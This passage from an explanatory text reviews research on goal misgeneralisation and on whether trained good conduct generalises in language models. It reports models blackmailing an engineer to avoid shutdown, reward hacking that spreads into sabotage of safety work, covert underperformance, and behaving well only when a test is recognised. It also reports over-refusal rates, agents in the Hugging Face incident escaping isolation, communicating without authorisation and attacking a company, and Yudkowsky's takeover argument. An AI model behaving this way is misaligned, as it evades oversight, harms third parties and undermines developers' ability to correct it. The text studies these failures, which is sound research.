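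A maze with the cheese in the corner cannot separate the two goals, because the best route to the cheese is also the best route to the corner. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere can separate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy gets a return for the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. In all other levels, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the proportion in deployment, and suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1.

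Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops short of the best possible average, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies

$$\text{loss in training}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{loss in deployment}>\beta C$$

where each loss is the shortfall from the best average return.

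Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and training stops when the average return is within 0.02 of the optimum. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns the best possible return in the other 99%. Even if it earns nothing in the distinguishing mazes, its average loss is at most 0.01, so it meets the stopping condition. If 90% of mazes in deployment are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

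The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Raising the proportion of distinguishing mazes to 5% would rule out this mouse, which would then lose more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 in training. But a mouse that ignored the cheese in only a few positions could still pass.

Theorem 2 concerns training that minimises the worst regret over all levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could in principle behave optimally, with zero regret, in every maze. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, so its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ for any mixture of those mazes. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, its average regret in deployment is at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.72 for the mouse that goes to the corner.

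However, the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter standard in Theorem 2. The corner-seeking mouse is within 0.01 of the best average return in training, but its worst regret is more than 0.8. Getting the worst regret down to 0.02 could take much more training, and it also depends on finding the worst mazes. If the search only finds mazes whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.07.

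The bound on the agent's loss weakens further when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. If training includes the two identical-looking shops whose buttons have opposite effects, the worst regret cannot fall below 0.5. The bound then rises to 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, even if deployment contains only shops where a perfect policy is possible.

### Testing the theory in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three maze environments. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third had keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the common mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the proportion of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also included runs with none and runs with only distinguishing mazes.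 Training ran for 200 million steps, or 400 million with keys and chests, and they then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes.

In two of the environments, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of training mazes distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents did well in ordinary mazes and usually reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had not simply lost their competence.

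PLR and ACCEL, which replay the levels with the highest estimated regret, did better in most cases. They replayed distinguishing mazes far more often than random sampling would have. In the corner environment, every version prevented the failure with 1% distinguishing mazes, and some did with fewer.

The main exception was ACCEL in the mazes with keys and chests, where it did worse than domain randomisation. Its estimate of regret, like MaxMC, relied on the highest return the agent had ever earned in the same maze. When there are only three chests, the agent rarely opens them quickly by chance, so the highest return stays low and the maze appears to leave little room to improve. The search therefore under-used the mazes that would have corrected the agent's goal.

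When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return, it prevented the failure in all three environments, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Finding that return for one maze with keys and chests required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection. This calculation has no obvious equivalent for a shopping website.

Longer training only partly made up for not finding the distinguishing mazes. In the dish environment, when 0.1% of mazes were distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With fewer such mazes, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

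The researchers also searched for mazes where the agent earned the lowest return. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the search stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

These results do not support a general rule for how many counterexamples are enough. Two per cent counterexamples made a large difference in CoinRun, but domain randomisation needed about 10% in two of the mouse environments. In one CoinRun experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was sufficient, but when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese around one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

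How the agent observes the world also matters. In the dish environment, six layers of the input marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the dish to one layer, domain randomisation became much less likely to produce the wrong goal. The robot at the junction showed the same effect when its lamp registered as 3 instead of 1.

### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

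Designers need not know the proxy in advance for the guarantee to hold, but they must be able to generate levels that expose it. When none of the original training mazes distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, ACCEL could not expose the wrong goal by moving only walls and the mouse's starting point, but it prevented the failure when it could also move the cheese.

Someone had therefore already thought to make the position of the cheese adjustable, but Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout any training period. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, even though she would prefer video calls. Its designers could have varied the restaurant, the time and the guests during training without separating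 the goal of meeting where she prefers from the goal of meeting in a restaurant.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned world models could supply a very wide range of situations, and that more capable systems should also be better at finding the ones that reveal a wrong goal. But even a better search can only find situations that its simulator can generate. If no simulated shop puts the badge on the wrong jacket, an agent that later encounters this may have to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help.

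The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Those levels are rare by construction, so designers are less likely to have checked them. Suppose one maze in 1,000 mistakenly gives the reward for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. This error lowers the average reward of a mouse that always goes to the cheese by only about 0.001, so standard training does little to change its behaviour. But the mouse's measured regret in the faulty maze is close to 1, so a search for high regret would replay that maze repeatedly and teach the mouse to go to the corner there.

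The opposite error would hide the agent's wrong goal. If the fifty-first shop rewarded any jacket with a badge, the badge-seeking agent would have no measured regret there, and the search would skip the shop that could have corrected it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases, and they leave methods that treat the true goal as uncertain there to future work.

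### Predicting goals from training history

Designers who cannot generate every situation that would reveal a wrong goal might still be able to predict which goals their training will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with agents that searched small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and 96 others on two goals in sequence, with 3 million steps per goal.

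They then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 276 pairs, made from 24 objects, and the agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. Training had contained no choices of this kind, so the agents could have acted erratically. Brown and Young tested for consistent preferences by giving each object $A$ a score $s_A$, with

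$$P(A\text{ rather than }B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Because the scores came from watching each agent's choices in other unfamiliar pairs, this figure describes how consistent the agents were, not how well their training history alone predicted their choices.

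The agent still had a preference for the features of an early goal after training on a different one. If the two goals shared a feature, its preference for that feature grew stronger, but it developed a weaker preference for the later goal's new feature than it otherwise would have. Shape usually influenced its preferences more than colour, and crosses had the most influence.

To predict these effects from training history alone, Brown and Young built a model that gives each colour and shape a value and treats an object's value as the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the object reaches a target value. In a simplified version, suppose that all features start at 0, learn equally fast and do not affect one another, and that the target is 4. The final values then depend on the order of training:

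| Trained on | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

After training on a red cross, the agent already gives a black cross a value of 2. Training on the black cross then adds only the 2 needed to reach the target, split equally between "black" and "cross". Black therefore ends at 1 instead of 2, and the agent would choose a red cross over a black one about 73% of the time, even though the black cross was its most recent goal.

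The full model also learns how strongly each feature affects training. If crosses are twice as salient as the colour red, for example, training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3.2 and "red" a value of 0.8. The agent would then choose a black cross over a red ring about 92% of the time. The model can also represent confusion between features, where training on one changes the value of another.

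Brown and Young fitted a model with one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model predicted the agents' preferences better than any of four simplified or altered versions. It kept this advantage when fitted only to agents with one training goal and tested on agents with two. A version that used only the last goal did clearly worse. But a version that left out the order of the goals came close to the full model, so the order accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents.

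Brown and Young trained only one agent for most histories and used a single type of network, so another type might favour colour over shape. Their model also starts from a list of ten colours and shapes that they built into the mazes. To predict the shopping agent's mistake in the same way, someone would first have to add the badge to the list.

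## Does good conduct trained into language models hold in new situations?

Developers train language models to be honest, avoid harm and follow instructions, but this training can't cover every situation a model will face. In experiments, rewarding good conduct in one kind of task has often improved conduct in others. Good conduct has carried over less well when models trained mainly in conversation began to act through software tools. As with goal misgeneralisation in game agents, training can leave open what a model does in a new situation. But a language model starts with extensive knowledge of how people and fictional machines behave, and it may fall back on that knowledge where this training doesn't determine what it does.

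### From conversation to action

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and other developers' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failure mainly to a gap in its safety training. Most of that training took place in ordinary chats without tools, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but in the blackmail scenario the model could read a company's emails and act on them.

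Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also describes language models that usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. In another study, standard RLHF corrected a misaligned model's conduct in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Similarly, a model that refuses to help a user lie about their age might still enter a false date of birth to get a youth discount when acting as a shopping agent.

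The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

### Misconduct can spread too

Reinforcement learning can also teach misconduct that spreads beyond the rewarded task. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). MacDiarmid's team first trained models on factual documents about *reward hacks*, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. They then applied reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks worked, and the models reliably learned to use them. At about the same point in training, the models also began to misbehave in other ways, including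 trying to sabotage safety work.

One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training makes some of them more likely. Rewarding a hack would then make the model more likely to act like a character who cheats, and to do other things such a character might do. The timing in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

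The same idea suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which instructs the model to misbehave during training. Misbehaviour then counts as following instructions, and the model is less likely to repeat it when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this type of intervention reduced the wider misconduct that came from reward hacking.

### Rewarding good traits in one field

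Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then used a language model to generate difficult conversations, each with criteria for judging the response, in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of standard training.

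The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Rewarding good conduct in these conversations also made it less likely to cheat at programming. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is still low on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

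The model needed a reward for handling difficult situations well, not just exposure to them. When the researchers rewarded the traits, it improved on seven of ten representative tests. When they kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the conduct tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

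### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 80% of test scenarios, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 20% of the rest. Its measured rate of misconduct is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. If further training does nothing except teach it to recognise 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.95%, even though it still misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real.

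Hidden misconduct is particularly difficult to test for. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the study showed that a model may pursue undesirable goals while appearing well behaved. Good answers alone are therefore weak evidence that training against covert actions has worked.

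To reduce the effect of test awareness, Jagadeesh and colleagues examined the 16 of their 53 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so its improvement was not confined to artificial scenarios. However, its average gain on the 16 tests was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test awareness could explain part of this difference, but the two sets also measured different kinds of conduct. The researchers accept that their results do not rule out test awareness.

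### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Examples of good conduct can leave open which principle a model should learn. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this by training two copies of a language model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy later preferred affordable items in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

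The cheese conversations fitted both principles, just as turning right at the junction fitted both the arrow and the lamp. The earlier documents determined which principle the model applied elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then used the method on scenarios in which an email agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Their documents explained why an AI should not put its own survival first, and the later examples were simple conversations without tools. The rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Training the models instead on good answers with written reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough examples, this training matched the new method on the second model, so the documents may matter less when other training is extensive.

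Kutasov and colleagues also found that training worked better when the example responses included ethical reasoning. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the blackmail test, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant avoided the misconduct. This reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to only 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

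In a very different set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of simulated dilemmas. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

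These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, although Kutasov and colleagues say they saw similar effects when they used the same situations in reinforcement learning. They do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

### Examples of well-behaved AI in pre-training

If a model relies on what it learned in pre-training when it meets an unfamiliar situation, changing the pre-training data might improve its conduct there. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the training data about AI. In one version, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well.

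The researchers tested the models with questions that offered one good and one bad action. The standard model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the additional documents. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%.

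The advantage remained after later training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the additional documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. But the models only had to choose between two written answers. The documents also did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave more widely.

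In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. Researchers took a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on those about badly behaved AI. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, without safety training.

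The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In agentic tests, which included some of the covert-action tests from Apollo's study, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which could have helped it learn good conduct later.

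The two studies differed in model size, amount of data and later training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Later training may be important. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but they used environments that targeted harmlessness. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had found ways to mitigate alignment failures, but acknowledged that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

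### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got around the restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal system not meant for this, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had authorised or directed the attack, and many of the agents were looking for answers to their test.

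OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. The records support persistence as a factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

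The link to training is less certain. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour, which it says "may have contributed" to the attack. It also believes that the unauthorised communication generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. OpenAI does not report comparing the model with one trained without these influences, so both explanations remain hypotheses.

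The attack is also not a clear case of good conduct breaking down in a new situation, because the agents had already practised parts of the behaviour. Agents had left their first unauthorised message during training in May and gained unintended internet access later that month. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but those who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise its significance. The agents could also build on one another's discoveries through the message board, so many were not starting from scratch.

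The reasoning that OpenAI published in August shows that at least some agents recognised that they might be doing something wrong. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might solve the task. A second paused over the same concern, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Early reports had suggested that the agents may not have understood that they were doing anything wrong, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered their work cheating.

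The setting also affected the agents' conduct. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, and later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the weeks when the behaviour first appeared.

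### Does competence generalise more readily than good values?

Some alignment researchers argue that competence carries over to new situations more easily than good values do. Almost any training environment rewards competence, even if its designers make mistakes. Suppose a shopping agent is trained in simulated shops, and some of them give it a higher score when it hides delivery charges from the customer. The agent still becomes better at searching, comparing and planning, but it also learns to deceive.

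An agent also tends to correct its errors of competence. If it misreads size charts, jackets get returned, and it has a reason to find the mistake because it needs the right size to achieve its goal. But an agent that has learned to hide charges may still achieve its goals. Even if it noticed the habit, it would judge it by the values it already has.

One reply is that values can apply wherever a model understands the situation. A model that has learned to be honest doesn't need a separate lesson for every new kind of lie, and it should get better at recognising lies as it becomes more capable. The spread of good conduct from health conversations to programming supports this. Competence doesn't always transfer easily either, as Xi and colleagues found when they moved agents to unfamiliar environments.

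Another reply is that a model could learn to aim for what its developers intend, and could then use their intentions to correct its other values. But training would first have to instil that aim accurately, and faulty rewards could interfere with it as they do with honesty.

Being more capable doesn't seem to automatically make an agent better at keeping to its task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and come across additional instructions, some relevant to the task and some distracting. Agents often followed both kinds. GPT-5.5 was the most capable at the tasks but did comparatively poorly at keeping to them, while Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well at keeping to its tasks as at completing them.

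Values also affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, then measured their adherence to 66 values in situations where two values conflicted. If a model's score for a value is $a$ before training on another value and $a'$ afterwards, the transfer is

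$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[6pt]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

For example, if training on fairness raises a model's honesty score from 0.60 to 0.80, the transfer is 0.5, because training has closed half the remaining gap. If the score falls to 0.45, the transfer is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how similar two values' written descriptions were and how much training on one value changed the other. The correlation was 0.45 when they instead compared the model's internal activity as it applied each value. Developers therefore cannot rely on the wording of their principles to predict what else training on one of them will change. The study used supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, so reinforcement learning might produce different patterns.

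### Would stranger training situations help?

Developers can try to make good conduct more reliable by rewarding it in more varied situations. Kutasov and colleagues tested a modest version of this by adding tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to environments that mostly contained harmful requests in simple chats. They left the requests unchanged and gave the model no reason to use the tools. Conduct in agentic tests then improved faster, by a small but significant margin. Irrelevant text similarly helped agents trained in ALFWorld and WebShop retain more of their skill in other environments.

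Training on more unusual situations might prepare a model for decisions that rarely arise in ordinary use, such as whether to resist being replaced. But contrived dilemmas look like tests, so a model might learn to behave well only when a situation seems contrived. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on simulated dilemmas and almost never committed blackmail in the test. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to behave well only when a situation seemed contrived, or it may have learned too narrow a lesson for some other reason.

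Training situations don't have to resemble tests of an AI. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma, but the improvement carried over to scenarios where the model had to act. Conversations based on real use could add variety without looking contrived, although they would contain few of the rare situations that cause most concern.

Recognising a test gives a model reason to behave well only if it expects good conduct to score well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being evaluated and often reasoned about how to satisfy the grader. Some already had the expected answer but continued because they believed, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they had found it.

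OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This would give them practice in situations like those of July. OpenAI would need to test the agents in situations it had kept out of training to find out whether they also behave well in new ones.

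## What can training do when one failure is unacceptable?

Reinforcement learning corrects a bad action by penalising it after the agent has taken it. That is too late for a *catastrophe*, a failure so bad that it must not happen even once. Suppose an agent maintains a company's database and can wipe the records and every backup. A large negative reward would teach the agent not to do this again, but the records would already be gone. Training can still help if it exposes the mistake in imagined episodes first, or if the company makes sure that no single mistake can do much damage. Researchers disagree about whether such methods would be enough for an AI system that could threaten humanity.

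Until the catastrophe happens, reward may encourage the behaviour that causes it. Suppose the agent earns 1 for finishing a maintenance job quickly and 0.9 if it first checks that the backups work. Skipping the check destroys the records in one job out of 10,000. An agent that skips it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If it does avoid disaster, skipping the check has always earned more reward, so training makes skipping more likely. Raising the penalty for lost records from 1 to a million would not change this, because the agent has not yet received the penalty.

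### Traps

A *trap* is a state from which no sequence of actions lets the agent achieve what it could have before, however much it learns afterwards. The wiped database is a trap, and so was the bare grid in the versions of the tree-chopping experiment where trees could not grow back.

A mistake can also create a trap by destroying the means of correcting mistakes. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers could repair its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one to repair that software.

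No learning rule can avoid every trap from experience alone. Suppose the database agent must issue one of two commands. One makes a backup and the other erases everything, but nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which. It can only guess, unless it already knows something about the commands from training or can ask someone.

A high average return can also hide traps. Yudkowsky compares traps to *gambler's ruin*, in which a gambler loses everything and can no longer bet. Suppose a gambler stakes all their money on each of ten bets, each with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it. Their expected wealth at the end is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times what they started with, but their chance of having any money left is only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%. A policy that maximises expected return can therefore be almost certain to end in a trap.

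### Penalising catastrophes that have not happened

In a model called *learning with catastrophes*, the agent receives the penalty before any real catastrophe happens. It goes through a series of real episodes, each producing a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. Its designers have an *oracle*, such as a human reviewer, that can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. They can give the oracle transcripts of episodes that never happened, so training can start before the first real episode. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, because there would be no time to review each action.

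One catastrophic transcript in a real episode counts as complete failure, so the designers judge a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there isn't one. They want the agent to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. In the database example, that policy always checks the backups and earns 0.9 per job, even though skipping the check would earn slightly more on average. The model assumes that at least one policy is safe whatever happens.

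With unlimited access to the oracle, the designers can make the agent safe by repeating this procedure before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and give the oracle each transcript.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent and return to step 1.
3. If the oracle finds none, let the agent begin the real episode.

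The procedure ends because the agent learns from each catastrophe. Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidate policies, at least one of which is safe, and discards any policy that causes a catastrophe. It can discard at most 999, so over any number of real episodes the designers run the search at most 999 times, plus once for each episode the search clears. For a more realistic learner, the limit is the number of corrections it needs to learn a safe policy.

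Unlike most guarantees about generalisation, this one doesn't depend on how closely the test resembles training, because the search has already covered every situation the agent could meet. But an exhaustive search is possible only for the simplest tasks. If the agent receives one of 10 possible observations at each step, an episode of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations. Checking a billion sequences per second would take about 3,200 years, and each additional step would multiply that by ten.

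### Training against an adversary

*Adversarial training* replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. The two play games before each real episode, which begins only after a fixed number of games in a row have ended safely. If the agent causes a catastrophe, the transcript enters the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count restarts. If a game ends safely, the adversary receives −1.

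The adversary works much like the teacher that looks for levels with high regret, except that it looks for catastrophes. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. A long series of safe games is only modest evidence of that. An agent that fails in 1% of games still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without a failure.

More games would help with failures that the adversary sometimes finds, but not with failures it cannot produce. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse had the wrong goal, but a search failed to expose this when every starting maze had the cheese in the corner and the search could not move it.

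An agent could also learn to recognise the situations the adversary creates and behave safely only in those, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done with the simulated dilemmas it was given.

### Catastrophes that no action could prevent

The assumption that some policy is always safe fails if the oracle judges only what happens to the database and the adversary can invent any environment. The adversary can then invent a fire that destroys the records whatever the agent does. It wins every game, and the agent is penalised for actions that had nothing to do with the loss.

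One solution is to restrict the adversary to environments where the agent can prevent the loss, but someone would have to know which environments those are. Alternatively, the oracle can judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. A transcript then counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous decision and people could reasonably expect it to handle the observations it received. An agent that passes this test may still be involved in a catastrophe, but it should not cause one through a decision it could have known was disastrous.

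This makes the oracle's job harder. A reviewer can easily see that a command erased the backups, but may not recognise a dangerous decision by a system that understands the consequences better than the reviewer does. The proposed remedy is for people and AI systems to judge transcripts together, as a team more capable than the agent in training. If the team misjudges a transcript, training could reward a decision it was meant to prevent.

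### When early mistakes are affordable

Foresight matters less if a few bad decisions cannot do much harm. Suppose the company keeps a copy of its records that the agent cannot touch, so the worst command would set it back only an hour's work. The agent may perform badly when it meets a new type of database, but its engineers can retrain it on the new decisions before the losses become large. In such a *low-stakes* setting, only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the agent.

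To define this more precisely, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the agent gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and makes every later decision well. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that any single output can make to this value. If the agent can learn from one decision only in time for the decision $k$ steps later, the aim is to keep its total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a well-behaved agent, within

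$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The square root comes from a standard result about gradient descent. Suppose the best weights are a distance $D$ from the starting weights, no gradient is longer than $G$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Without delays, the extra loss compared with the best weights is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the agent takes a long time to reach good weights. A high one makes the second term large, because the agent overreacts to each new example. Choosing $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances the two and gives a total of $DG\sqrt{T}$. The result holds for *convex* losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex, so the bound is not proven for them, though researchers think it is a realistic goal.

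With the constant set to 1, $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, the bound is $100\sqrt{T}$. After a million decisions it is 100,000, which is 10% of $\rho T$, the most the agent could have lost. After a hundred million decisions it is a million, or 1% of $\rho T$. For the first 10,000 decisions the bound is at least $\rho T$, so it guarantees nothing.

It also guarantees nothing if one decision can destroy everything. Suppose a million decisions are worth 1 each, but a single command could wipe out all of that value. Then $\rho$ is a million, and the bound becomes 1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 billion. That is 100,000 times as much as there is to lose, so an agent that wiped the database on its first day would still be within the bound. Running the agent for longer wouldn't help, since a larger $T$ only raises the bound. Traps make $\rho$ this large because $U_t$ already assumes that the agent makes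 every later decision well.

Low stakes do not remove the need for generalisation either. Retraining lets the agent adjust to each new situation, but the training signal must already be correct in that situation. Suppose the database agent starts approving payments as well. If the people who score its work cannot recognise a disguised fraud, every round of retraining makes such frauds more likely. Even with many safeguards against sudden change, conditions could get steadily worse through thousands of small decisions that nobody understood.

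### The first critical try

For a sufficiently powerful AI system, one failure could be the loss of human control over the future. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, argues that its developers will have only one chance to prevent this. His argument has four main premises:

1. At some point, developers will run an AI system that could kill everyone if it tried.
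2. If that system is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with human survival, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.
3. Every earlier test takes place while failure is survivable, so whatever keeps the system safe must carry over from those conditions to the dangerous ones.
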